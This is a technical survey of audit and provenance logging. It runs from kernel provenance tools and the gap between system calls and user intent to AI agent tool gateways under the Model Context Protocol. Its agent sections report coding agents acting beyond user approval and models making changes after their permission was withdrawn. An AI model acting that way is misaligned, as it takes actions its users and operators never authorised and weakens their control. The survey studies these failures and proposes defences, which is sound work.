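### Records lost on the way to the log

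An operation can reach the right hook and still be missing from the log, because a busy monitor can run out of buffer space and drop records. Houssel and colleagues applied their loss test to five open-source provenance systems. For each workload they chose one type of event, called the witness event, and calculated

loss = (1 − n_traced / n_expected) × 100%

Here n_expected is the number of witness events the workload produced, and n_traced is the number in the tool's output. If a script creates 50,000 processes and the tool records 2,000, the loss is 96%. The workloads were the same as in their comparison of eBPF program types, but each tool ran on its own virtual machine with its default settings.

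The four tools that build provenance graphs (CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE) lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. SPADE, which gets its events from Linux Audit, lost 91 to 99%. CamFlow lost about 95% in the network workload, where it also increased processor time by 55%. It lost no events in the process workload, where it built a graph with 351,000 nodes and 494,000 edges.

The remaining tool, eAudit, lost nothing in any workload, although it monitors 81 system calls, more interfaces than any of the others. Its overhead was 5.9% in the network workload and 12% in the file workload. It stores events in a compact form and gives each processor core its own buffer. It also does less work while recording, because it writes a stream of system calls without building the graph itself. The process workload alone produced 4.1 million edges in that stream. This shows that a tool can record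 events at this rate without loss, but not that it could also build a graph as fast.

Losses on this scale are especially harmful to a graph, because following data from one file to another requires several events. If a tool loses 96% of its events at random, a path of two events has a 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% chance of surviving. Real losses probably come in bursts when a buffer is full, so some stretches of activity may be recorded in full and others not at all.

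The formula covers only one type of event per workload, and a tool may lose other types at a different rate. It also doesn't show whether events were lost because the kernel's buffer overflowed or because the program that builds the graph discarded them. If a tool recorded some events twice, the duplicates would hide an equal number of losses.

Each workload performs its 50,000 operations in a sustained burst, and most machines are less busy most of the time, so a loss of 96% in the test doesn't mean that a tool would lose 96% of an ordinary day's events. An administrator who expected heavy load could enlarge the buffers or record fewer types of events, but Houssel and colleagues did not test how much that would help. Still, an administrator who changes nothing gets the default settings, and an investigator may later need to reconstruct a sudden burst of activity.

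Zero loss also doesn't rule out the gaps described earlier. eAudit attaches its programs to system calls, and the workloads make ordinary system calls. A tool could record all of those calls and still have no record of a file that an io_uring worker thread opened.

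## From accurate records to what a user was doing

If every record in a log were true and none were missing, an investigator could establish which files a process read, how many bytes it sent and to which address. The investigator might still not know whether someone was backing up the files or stealing them.

### A backup and a theft with the same records

A company keeps its engineering drawings in `/srv/designs`. An employee uses a backup program to copy them to an online storage provider over an encrypted connection. One Friday the employee enters a new storage account in the program's settings file and starts the program. Its system calls include these, simplified and for one drawing only:

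```
openat      /srv/designs                    returns descriptor 3
getdents64  descriptor 3                    returns the file names
openat      /srv/designs/pump.dwg           returns descriptor 4
read        descriptor 4                    65,536 bytes
socket                                      returns descriptor 5
connect     descriptor 5, to 203.0.113.20   success
write       descriptor 5                    65,624 bytes
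```

In one version, the company has moved to a new storage account and a manager has asked for a fresh backup. In the other, the employee is about to join a competitor, and the new account belongs to the employee. The provider serves both accounts from the same address. The account name appears only in the settings file and the encrypted traffic, and system call records don't contain file contents or decrypted traffic. The byte counts also match if the two account names have the same length.

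Any method that uses only these records must give the same answer for the backup and the theft. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of theft after reading the log = odds before × P(records | theft) / P(records | backup)

When the theft and the backup are equally likely to produce these records, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the estimate before reading the log was that one such upload in 1,000 is a theft, it is still one in 1,000 afterward. This is true whether a detection rule, a statistical model, a language model or an experienced analyst analyzes the log.

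Many thefts leave different records from honest work, because the thief works at an odd hour, uses another program or sends the data to a new address. The fraction is then no longer 1, and the log helps distinguish the two. But an honest employee can also work late or use a new server, so the log may raise the probability of theft without proving it.

An investigator can describe the Friday upload at several levels:

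| Level | In the backup | In the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: one request to the kernel | Read `pump.dwg` | The same |
| Activity: what a group of operations achieves | Copy a directory to a remote server | The same |
| Application's purpose: what the program is for | Keep spare copies of files | The same |
| Person's intent: why someone ran it | Protect the company's drawings | Take them to a competitor |

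System call records describe the first level directly. *WATSON* (Zeng, Chua and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between these low-level events and the behavior behind them a semantic gap. To narrow it, a monitor needs information from another source.

### Records from inside the application

In 1997 Price surveyed the data that misuse detection systems relied on, including the audit logs of Sun's and Cray's versions of Unix. Kuperman and Spafford (1998), in *Generation of Application Level Audit Data via Library Interposition*, quote Price's conclusion that application-level audit data is "often insufficient". Application developers have to write the code that produces such data, and many don't.

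Kuperman and Spafford found a way to get some of it without changing the application. Most programs rely on shared libraries, which are files of ready-made functions. On Solaris and Linux, a user can tell the system to look for functions in an additional library first. Library interposition uses this as follows:

1. The program calls a library function such as `strcpy`, which copies text from one place in memory to another.
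2. The system directs the call to a function of the same name in the added library.
3. That function writes a log record and calls the original `strcpy`.
4. It passes the original's result back, and the program continues as usual.

`strcpy` doesn't enter the kernel, so even a complete system call log doesn't record calls to it. Those calls matter for security because `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. The added library can also keep track of earlier calls and detect risky sequences, such as opening a file by name and later changing the permissions of whatever has that name. During ordinary use of a Red Hat 5.1 machine, the library detected two unreported race conditions of this kind, in the text editor Vim and the copying program `cp`.

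In the backup example, such a library could record the account name before the program encrypted it. But the application has more control over these records than over the kernel's. A program with its library functions built in doesn't use the added library, and a program's own calls to the logging system can redirect the library's messages. Kuperman and Spafford therefore offered the method as a source of audit data, not a guarantee of security. Houssel and colleagues describe the opposite trade-off for kernel records, which are harder to interpret but work for any application.

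### When every output seems to depend on every input

Complete records may not even establish the activity. Suppose the backup program runs for weeks, reads 100 directories and makes one upload after each. The log shows the order of the reads and uploads, but not what the program did with the data in its memory. The tenth upload could contain data from any of the ten directories read by then. A provenance graph that leaves out no possible source needs

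1 + 2 + … + 100 = 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050

links, of which only 100 are real. An investigator who starts from the last upload has 100 directories to consider. If another long-running program filled each of those directories and had 100 earlier inputs of its own, there could be 10,000 possible sources one step further back. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) demonstrates the effect with a staged attack. Over 29 minutes, a user with a mail program and Firefox open viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites. A link in one email led to a page that delivered a malicious program. An administrator who traced that program back through Linux Audit's records reached Firefox, and from there 225 network connections.

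Time stamps did not identify which connection led to the file write. Firefox queues requests to write files, and a different thread carries them out later. The connection closest in time to the write was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

### Splitting a program's work into units

Long-running programs mostly repeat a loop in which they wait for a request, handle it and wait for the next. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs, and all of them had this structure. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit:

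1. A user runs the program on a few ordinary tasks while BEEP records its loops, system calls and memory accesses.
2. BEEP selects the outer loops that make system calls for input or output. Of Firefox's 25,564 loops, it selects nine.
3. It finds the instructions that hand work from one unit to another, for example through a queue in memory.
4. It adds code to the program at these points. The code makes special system calls, so Linux Audit's log also contains the unit boundaries and the handovers.
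5. When an investigator picks a suspicious event, BEEP follows the log backward and keeps only the units that lead to it.

In the backup example, each upload would then be linked only to the directory that the program read in the same unit. The table compares the graphs that Lee and colleagues obtained from Linux Audit alone and from Linux Audit with BEEP.

| Investigation | Connections, Audit alone | Connections, BEEP | Links, Audit alone | Links, BEEP |
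|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the malicious program | 251 | 6 | 354 | 23 |
| Leak of a secret file | 38 | 1 | 51 | 6 |
| Average for 100 files | 201 | 11 | 786 | 67 |

The 100 files were a random sample of those that one person's laptop accessed in 24 hours. This test shows that BEEP makes graphs smaller, but not that the smaller graphs are accurate, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare them with the files' true histories. The two attacks are better evidence of accuracy because the researchers staged them and knew what had happened. BEEP slowed the programs they timed by less than 1.4%.

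In the leak, an employee opened three secret files and two web pages in Vim, copied text from one of the files into a page, and downloaded the page at home. Linux Audit's records linked all three secret files to 38 possible connections. BEEP identified the right file and the right connection. But an employee who published the same text on a manager's instructions would have produced the same graph, so BEEP could not establish the employee's intent.

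BEEP's outside information is a model of how each program works, built from training runs. If those runs miss one of the ways a program hands over work, BEEP can drop the real cause from the graph. If BEEP mistakes routine memory management for a handover, it adds false links. If nobody has prepared a program, BEEP treats the whole process as one unit, and the dependence explosion returns.

Lee and colleagues tested the first risk by reducing the training tasks for five programs. BEEP found the same loops each time. It selected different handover instructions only for Vim, and these still worked in every scenario they tried. However, *MPI*, which Ma, Zhai and colleagues published in 2017, describes complete and correct training as highly challenging. Their alternative avoids training and uses annotations to split a program's work into its high-level tasks. They report cleaner graphs than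 BEEP's, although someone has to decide what counts as a task.

### Grouping events into behaviors

An analyst who has a small, accurate graph still has to recognize what its events add up to. The system that Zeng and colleagues built, WATSON, sorts events into groups for an analyst to label. (Its name refers to Sherlock Holmes's companion, not to the Watson who studied wrappers.) They define a behavior as a goal that the user intends to achieve, such as compiling a program. WATSON looks for behaviors in the records of each login session:

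1. It turns each event into a triple. For example, (`cc1`, read, `a.c`) means that a part of the C compiler read a source file.
2. It learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each element, so that in the triples from the log, first element + operation ≈ last element. Two files that the compiler uses in the same way get similar vectors, whatever their names.
3. Starting from a file or connection, it follows the data forward and collects the events along the way.
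4. It adds up the vectors of these events, with more weight on rare ones. The weight of event e is log(S/Sₑ), where S is the number of sessions and Sₑ is the number that contain e. In a log of 1,000 sessions, an event that occurs in all of them has weight 0, and one that occurs in ten has weight 4.6 (using natural logarithms).
5. It compares the totals and groups those whose similarity is at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. An analyst then labels one representative of each group.

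Zeng and colleagues tested WATSON on 25 behaviors (17 everyday tasks and eight simulated attacks) in 5,280 sessions. For each behavior, WATSON used one session as an example and searched the others for matches. The average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of matches that were correct, was 92.8%. WATSON missed four of the 80 attack sessions and wrongly matched two of the 5,200 other sessions to an attack. However, the researchers chose the 0.85 threshold and other settings to get the best score in these same experiments, so WATSON would probably do somewhat worse on new logs.

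One of their examples resembles the backup and the theft. A software tester copies `secret.txt` to a file called `Pro2.c`, runs the compiler on it and uploads it to a code-sharing site, so that the theft looks like ordinary programming. WATSON distinguishes this from real programming because the compilation fails and no data flows from the file to a finished program. If the secret had been working source code, the compilation could have succeeded and that difference would have disappeared.

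The scores also suggest that WATSON recognizes activities more than goals. Two users wrote and uploaded programs, one with the editor `vim` and the other with `vi`. The test counted these as different behaviors, but WATSON grouped them together, which seems more sensible. As a result, only about half of its matches for each counted as correct. Two users had the same goal of downloading and compiling reference code, but their scores were 94.2% and 83.5%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that how well WATSON can recognize a behavior depends on the system operations, not the task.

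Much of the meaning comes from the analyst's labels. When a new group of events is similar enough to a stored example, WATSON gives it that example's label. If an analyst had labeled an earlier upload of the drawings "backup", the theft would get the same label. WATSON also doesn't solve dependency explosion, so it relies on a list of places, including Firefox, where it stops following data. A badly chosen entry on that list would cut a real chain of events.

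### Joining the application's log to system records

Many applications already write logs with details that the kernel lacks. Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020), in *OmegaLog*, give the example of a web server that handles two requests. The system records show reads from two network addresses, reads of two pages and two replies, and a graph built from them links either address to either page. The server's log has one line per request, which names the page. OmegaLog uses such lines both to describe the work and to mark where one piece of work ends:

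1. Before the program runs, OmegaLog analyzes its machine code to find the log messages it can write and the orders in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module catches each message as the program writes it. The module adds the process ID, thread ID and time, and puts the message in the same log as Linux Audit's records.
3. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to the possible orders. When a sequence is complete, it closes the unit and attaches the messages to that part of the graph.

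If the backup program logged the name of the storage account, OmegaLog would attach that name to the upload. An investigator could then use the name and a list of the company's accounts, rather than the system calls, to tell the backup from the theft.

In a test case from Hassan and colleagues, an administrator had misconfigured a file server, and someone downloaded a sensitive file. System records alone showed that the server had read the file, but not which user received it. OmegaLog's graph also showed the receiving address and the login name. Like Linux Audit's `auid` field, the login name identifies an account rather than the person using it.

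The method depends on developers having logged the right things. Hassan and colleagues surveyed 79 long-running programs. Fifteen had no usable log messages in their main loops, including 12 of the 17 programs with graphical interfaces. None of the four PDF readers logged opening a file. OmegaLog also has to find the messages in the machine code. It recovered more than 90% of them in 14 of the 18 programs tested, but only 64% in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download tool `wget`. OmegaLog caused an average slowdown of 4%.

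The graph becomes less precise when log messages are missing and can be wrong when they are misleading. If a program handles several requests at once and logs one line at the end of each, OmegaLog can assign system calls to the wrong request. OmegaLog also assumes that no intruder has taken control of the program, because an intruder could make the program log false messages. It can establish which process wrote "backup complete", but not whether the backup was complete or the account belonged to the company.

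### Joining events on the screen to system records

*UISCOPE* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of an office clerk, Bob, who clicks a button labeled "Get iPad" on a web page. An invisible frame over that button contains the "Transfer" button from the website of Bob's bank, where he is logged in. The click sends company money to a criminal's account, and investigators want to know whether Bob stole the money or was tricked. The system records show that Bob's browser connected to the bank, which would be true in either case.

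UIScope, a system for Windows, adds records of what was on the screen:

1. It uses the operating system's accessibility service, which lets people with disabilities control programs in other ways, to record clicks and the buttons, links and text in each window.
2. It collects system events from Windows's built-in tracing.
3. It assigns each new connection or file to the most recent event on the screen.
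4. It assigns later activity on that connection or file to the same screen event, even if the user has moved on to something else.

For Bob, the combined graph shows two buttons in the same position, with "Transfer" over "Get iPad". This is strong evidence for the innocent explanation, because it shows that Bob clicked a button he could not see.

Yang and colleagues measured UIScope's accuracy by running scripted tasks in 12 programs that do little in the background. UIScope linked 99.97% of system events to the right screen event, compared with 97.41% when it used time stamps alone. In Chrome, they loaded 10 to 30 randomly chosen websites in turn and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The share of correct links ranged from 87% to 96%.

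Most of the mistakes happen when a page opens new connections later, such as when an advertisement reloads on a timer. UIScope then links the connection to whatever the user is looking at by then. Yang and colleagues point out that such mistakes usually add some unnecessary items to a graph, which an investigator can work around. They matter more when the investigation is about a person, because the graph may link someone's click to an unrelated website.

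Collecting these records takes little storage or processing. On seven volunteers' machines, they took up about 3 MB per hour, and 13 of 14 programs slowed by less than 1%. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the log includes text from the screen, which in Bob's case includes the bank balance.

Even this evidence doesn't show what Bob wanted. The screen and system records could be the same if Bob had helped set up the page to give himself an excuse. To rule that out, investigators would have to find out who owned the receiving account and whether Bob was connected to them. In the backup example, a record of the employee clicking "Back up now" would be the same in both versions, so the useful evidence would be the manager's request and the storage account owner's name.

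## What a tool gateway records and what the tool does

If an AI agent had uploaded the engineering drawings, a log of its actions might have included the name of the storage account. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step toward a goal and the software around the model carries it out. The model can't read a disk or open a network connection itself, so it writes each tool call as readable text, and the software returns the result. A log of tool calls therefore shows the purpose of the work more clearly than a log of system calls does, but it shows the effects less directly because it doesn't record what the tool does while it runs.

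Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 to replace the various separate ways of connecting models to tools (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SMCP*). The application that contains the model is called the host. A client inside the host sends requests to servers, and each server offers one or more tools. A server can be a small program on the same computer or a company's online service. The tool gateway sits between the client and the server and logs each request and reply.

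### A test run that returns "success"

Suppose the developer of an online shop asks an agent to fix a rounding error. The agent edits the code and then runs the project's test script with a tool called `run_command`. The gateway's log entry, in simplified form, is:

```
time     2026-12-01 10:14:07
server   build-tools
request  id=41  tools/call  name=run_command
         arguments={"command": "sh ./run_tests.sh", "dir": "/work/shop"}
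reply    id=41  after 38.2 seconds  isError=false
         content="success"
```

This is good evidence that the gateway forwarded this request to the server and that this reply came back 38 seconds later. The command is easy to read, and nobody has to decode registers or join a pathname to a working directory from another record. But the entry leaves out most of what happened on the server:

- The script's contents. `run_tests.sh` could have been three lines long or three hundred, and the agent may have edited it a minute earlier.
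- Child processes. The shell may have started a test program, which may have started a database and a web browser.
- Files written. The tests may have left reports and temporary files, or overwritten part of the shop's code.
- Remote effects. A test of the checkout page may have contacted a payment company, using either a test account or, if someone had made a mistake in the settings, the real one.

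A system call log from the server's machine could contain most of the processes and files, but the gateway's log has none of them because the shell's work doesn't pass through the gateway.

The word "success" is ambiguous. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, separates two kinds of failure. If the request is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool fails while doing the work, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The server's developer has to decide what counts as the second kind of failure. One developer might set the flag whenever a command exits with an error code, and another only if the command could not start. Exit codes can also mislead, because a shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command. If `run_tests.sh` ends by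 printing "done", it can return the code for success even if every test failed.

The `success=yes` in a Linux Audit record is narrower than the "success" in the gateway's log, but more reliable. The kernel that writes the audit record also carried out the call, and the manual defines what the return value means. In the gateway's log, whoever wrote the tool decides what counts as "success".

### Where the comparison with system calls holds

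System call wrappers can log false pathnames because of pointer arguments, which tool calls don't have. The message to the gateway contains the text of the command, and the client can't change the gateway's copy after it arrives. A gateway that logs the same bytes it forwards therefore has no syntactic race. In this respect its log is like the `name` field in a Linux Audit record.

Whether a gateway's log matches the message the server receives depends on how the developer builds the gateway. Some gateways might decode a message, log a few fields and write a new message for the server, and a bug could make the log differ from the new message. MCP also lets a server ask clients to copy chosen arguments into the headers of the web request, so that equipment along the way can route the call without reading its body. If a gateway logs only the headers, its log is correct only if the client copied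 the values correctly.

The number of log entries can also differ from the number of operations. A server may answer a call by asking for more information, such as the user's GitHub name. The client then sends the call again with the answer and a new `id`, so the log shows two requests for one operation. Similarly, a supervisor that logs every notification records a restarted system call more than once.

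Tool names can also be ambiguous, like pathnames in containers. Two containers can each have an `/etc/passwd`, and two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification requires no global naming scheme, and it warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique either. The gateway should therefore log the address or verified identity of the server it connected to.

Semantic races do affect tool logs. An argument can be a file path, a web address or a record number, and what it refers to can change while the text stays the same. The Model Context Protocol's example is a shopping basket. One call creates the basket and returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which later calls pass as an ordinary string. The server stores the basket's contents and looks them up each time. A log entry for "check out basket `bsk_a1b2c3`" would be correct but wouldn't show what the customer bought.

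In the test-script example, suppose the developer reads `run_tests.sh` at 10:13 and approves the command. A colleague's update replaces the script a few seconds later, and the server runs the new version at 10:14. The approval, the log entry and the server's copy of the request all contain `sh ./run_tests.sh`, but the developer never approved the code that ran.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had this flaw until March 2026. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a script could change between approval and execution while the approved command that named it stayed the same. The developers fixed this by tying the approval to a snapshot of the script, so that OpenClaw would refuse to run a script that no longer matched. Their first attempt covered shell scripts and a few other kinds, but a maintainer who reviewed it the next day found two kinds it had missed.

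*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, including this one, in which OpenClaw, Cursor or Claude Code did something outside a user's approval or an operator's policy. In five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script, a symbolic link or the policy itself. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out.

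So most of these failures were not races. If such a command passed through a gateway, the log would contain its full arguments and be more accurate than the user's memory of the approval. The 17 cases include only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed, so they can't show how often approvals fail in practice.

### Changes between one tool call and the next

An agent's own checks can also go out of date before it acts on them. An agent might read a calendar with one call, find that three o'clock is free, and book a meeting with the next. If a colleague takes the slot between the two calls, the agent acts on old information.

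Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of tasks called TOCTOU-Bench to study this. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They removed tasks about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and tasks that needed fewer than two tool calls. That left 66. They checked each task's user request and reference sequence of calls for a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. They found this pattern in 56 of the 66 tasks.

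The proportion is high partly because the criterion is broad. Most useful tasks involve looking something up and then acting on it. The label means that a change at the wrong moment could cause an error, whether or not anyone made such a change.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defenses:

| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
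| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o marks risky pairs of tools in advance from their descriptions, and a monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair | The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
| Tool fusing | A single tool performs both calls of a risky pair, with no model step in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

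With all three defenses in place, the share of executed task runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight to about five, which is too small to show much about the defenses.

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the flaws that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, both percentages leave out most of the flawed runs.

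The shorter gap is a clearer result, although 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to change a record. Fusing works best when the second call doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the first result. If the fused tool runs on the server, though, the gateway logs one call instead of a read and a write, and the log may no longer include the value the agent relied on.

An ordinary gateway log helps an investigator find places where this could have happened, because it records each read and the later call that relied on it. It records a change made between the two only if that change also went through the gateway, so a meeting that a colleague books from a phone would not appear.

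### Changes on a web page before a click

Browser agents can go wrong within a single step. The agent looks at a page, the model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page may change before the click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem with a function Bind(a, s), which gives the thing that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s₁ is the state when the agent looked and s₂ the state when it acted, the agent is exposed when

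Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The test script fits the same definition. The action is `sh ./run_tests.sh`, and Bind gives the code in the file at each moment.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages they had built. The pages changed in three ways. On some, the layout changed, for example when a subscription pop-up appeared where a link had been. On others, the data changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to pay up to $600. The rest had a time limit, such as a login code that expired before the agent could enter it.

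Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine. Those three select a button by its identity in the page's code, while most of the others click at a position on the screen. If the chosen button disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting by identity is like using a file descriptor rather than a pathname, and it doesn't protect against changed contents either. The "Buy" button is still the same button after the price goes up, so a log entry for the click would be correct but wouldn't show the price change.

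As a defense, Jiang and colleagues had the browser monitor for changes while the model was choosing an action, then check for them immediately before the action. They tested one agent ten times on each of the 14 cases. The agent failed every case without the check and none with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

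The check cancels the action and alerts the user, so a failure rate of zero means the agent did nothing wrong, but it may not have finished its tasks. The check could cancel many harmless clicks on a page with constantly changing advertisements.

Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and attributes the findings of both studies to the same cause, that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi finds the same cause in permissions that outlast their task and in tools whose behavior a client checks only when it first connects. A log that identifies a tool only by name has the same weakness. The operator of the `build-tools` server could replace the program behind `run_command` overnight, and the next day's entries would look the same.

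### When no reply comes back

Sometimes the gateway forwards a request and receives nothing, because the connection drops or the server takes too long. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, propose a way to describe such cases that separates events in the outside world from what the runtime, the software that runs the agent's calls, has learned about them. Three of the terms in their model are enough for a simple case:

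- attempt(a, ℓ) means that the runtime makes attempt a at an operation ℓ, such as paying an invoice.
- externalize(a, e) means that the attempt produces an effect e in the world, such as a payment.
- observe(a, s) means that the runtime classes the outcome of the attempt as s, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

An effect either happened or didn't, so "unknown" describes only the runtime's information. Trofimov and Novikov use this model to define eight anomalies, or patterns where the effects that remain don't fit the outcome of the whole task. Two of the anomalies begin with the same log entry.

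The first is a duplicated effect. Here the runtime pays an invoice, gets no reply and tries again:

| Step | In the world | Runtime's information | Gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The payment goes through | Unknown | Request forwarded, no reply |
| Second attempt | Another payment goes through | Confirmed | Request forwarded, reply "paid" |

The log has one confirmed payment, but the bank statement has two. If the first request had never reached the bank, the log would be the same, but the bank would have made only one payment. An investigator can't tell from the gateway's log which of these happened.

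The other anomaly is a missing effect. An order is complete only when the customer has paid. The runtime calls `pay_invoice`, gets no reply, and marks the order complete as if the payment had worked, but no payment took place. The gateway again records "request forwarded, no reply", the same entry as for the first attempt in the table, when the payment did go through.

The gateway's log can settle some of these cases. If the reply was lost between the gateway and the client, the log has information that the runtime lacked. If the reply was lost before it reached the gateway, only the payment service can establish what happened.

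Until it does, every course of action has a risk. Trying again may duplicate the payment, and continuing may leave it missing. Issuing a refund may return money that nobody paid, and canceling the order may leave a payment in place. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the order unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the runtime cannot remove this choice, however careful it is. The service has to provide a means of resolving it, for example by supporting status queries or by returning the original result, instead of paying again, when a request repeats an operation number.

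### What tools declare about themselves

MCP has four optional labels in a tool's description that could help a runtime or an investigator tell whether the tool is safe to call twice. They mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), all four are hints and are not guaranteed to describe the tool's behavior. Clients must not trust them unless they trust the server.

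Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the labels. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry and contacted all 9,234 servers listed with an online address. About half returned a list of tools, 98,291 in total. The researchers read the labels but did not call any tools.

At least one of the four labels was set on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four labels on every one. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no label. The label for destructive tools is the most relevant to risk, and it matters only for tools that can change something. Only 12.9% of all tools could make changes, according to their own labels, and had this label set.

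Even if every tool had complete labels, the payment case would remain unresolved. A label can mark a call as safe to repeat, but the standard labels have no place for an operation number, a way to check on an earlier attempt, or a way to undo it. Some tools offer these features through their own arguments, so the survey shows what the standard labels can express, not everything the tools can do. The survey also covers only servers that answered over the internet, and many MCP servers run on the user's own machine.

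### Replies that report changes that never happened

Even a reply that arrives on time can be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an example in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated electronic health record system. When an agent asks to add to or change a patient's record, the software checks the request's format and replies that the request was accepted and "executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark makes the change.

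The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent gets no indication of it. The program that grades the agent also treats the success message as evidence. No records changed, so the published success rates for such tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, measure only whether each agent sent the right request.

Bellibatlu and colleagues call this a phantom effect: the tool signals success, but the change it advertises is absent. In a partial effect, some of the advertised changes happen and others don't. To find such faults, they wrote down what each tool promises, in its description or its replies, as conditions that a program can check. For three of the four benchmarks they audited, the program then did the following:

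1. It started a fresh copy of the simulated environment and saved its state.
2. It called the tool with chosen arguments.
3. It saved the state again and compared the difference with the tool's promises.

A person then confirmed each fault by reading the source code. For MedAgentBench, the researchers did all the checking by hand.

The main audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change something, and found seven faulty tools and MedAgentBench's grading problem. An airline tool cancels a reservation without making the seats available again. A car rental tool includes the return time in its confirmation but doesn't store it. In a simulated phone company, a tool that adds mobile data is described as requiring an active line, but it also adds data to a suspended line and bills for it.

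AgentDojo, the source of the TOCTOU-Bench tasks, has 25 tools that make changes. The researchers eventually wrote conditions for all of them, and at least five behave differently from their descriptions. One of these, the tool for canceling a calendar event, only marks the event as canceled, so a search still finds it. According to the tool's description, the event will no longer appear in the calendar.

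The real number may be higher, because the checking program missed most of the faults planted to test it. But the tools were simulated, and the researchers chose two of the four benchmarks because they already knew of defects there. A real hospital would probably notice quickly if its system saved nothing. The audit doesn't measure how often commercial tools give false replies, but it shows how easily a tool can give one, since the success message is often a fixed line of text that the program returns whether or not the rest of the code worked.

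If a gateway had logged the MedAgentBench calls, it would have copied every request and reply exactly. Unlike a system call monitor that misreads an argument, the gateway would have made no mistake, but its log would still be misleading.

### What the gateway can fix and what the tool must supply

Some of these problems need only a better gateway, and others need information that only the tool or its machine can supply:

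| Problem | What a gateway can do alone | What the tool could add |
|---|---|---|
| The log differs from the request | Log the exact bytes it forwards | Nothing needed |
| The request differs from what the user approved | Compare them before forwarding | Nothing needed |
| A path or record number leads to something new | Look it up first, though it may change again | The version or contents it actually used |
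| No reply arrives | Log the request as unanswered | A status query or an operation number |
| A reply reports a change that did not happen | Read the record afterward, if a tool allows it | A reply based on the stored result |
| A script starts processes and writes files | Nothing | A list of them, if the tool keeps one |

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that compares the payments an agent makes in a browser with what the user approved. When the user approves a payment, the system saves the recipient and the amount, then checks both again as the browser sends the request. Because the system checks the request as it leaves the browser, changes to the web page after the approval don't matter. A gateway could do the same for any argument whose full value is in the message.

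That method doesn't work for the test script, because the message contains only the script's name. A gateway with access to the same disk could read `run_tests.sh` and log its contents, but the server would then open the file separately, which repeats the mistake of the system call wrapper. The server can avoid this by reading the script once, running that copy, and returning a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) to identify what it ran. The hash still wouldn't cover the test files the script loads or software it downloads.

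Reading a record after trying to change it would have exposed the fault in MedAgentBench, where agents can look up patient records but can't alter them. This check gives weaker evidence on a busy system, since someone else may have changed the record in the meantime.

Permission to act has a similar timing problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before it made its first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and every run got full marks because the benchmark checked only the final database. An agent could have asked whether it still had permission, but permission can be withdrawn between the answer and the change. The same can happen when a gateway checks permission before forwarding a call.

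In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the service checks the permission and makes the change in one indivisible step. This blocked every unauthorized change in those tasks and added less than a millisecond on average. The service's developers must build in the check and list every fact the permission depends on. If a separate service handles approvals, it can issue a single-use pass for the change, but the pass may remain valid for a short time after the user withdraws approval.

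The log format can also make the tool's own evidence easier to find. In the extended version of MCP that Hou and colleagues propose, each entry has the identities of the user, agent and tool, a number that links all the calls in a task, and the tool's signature on its reply. The signature shows who sent the reply and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the reply is true. MedAgentBench's false "executed successfully" would still be false if it were signed. A reference to the tool's own audit record is a more useful field, because an investigator could look there for the stored result.

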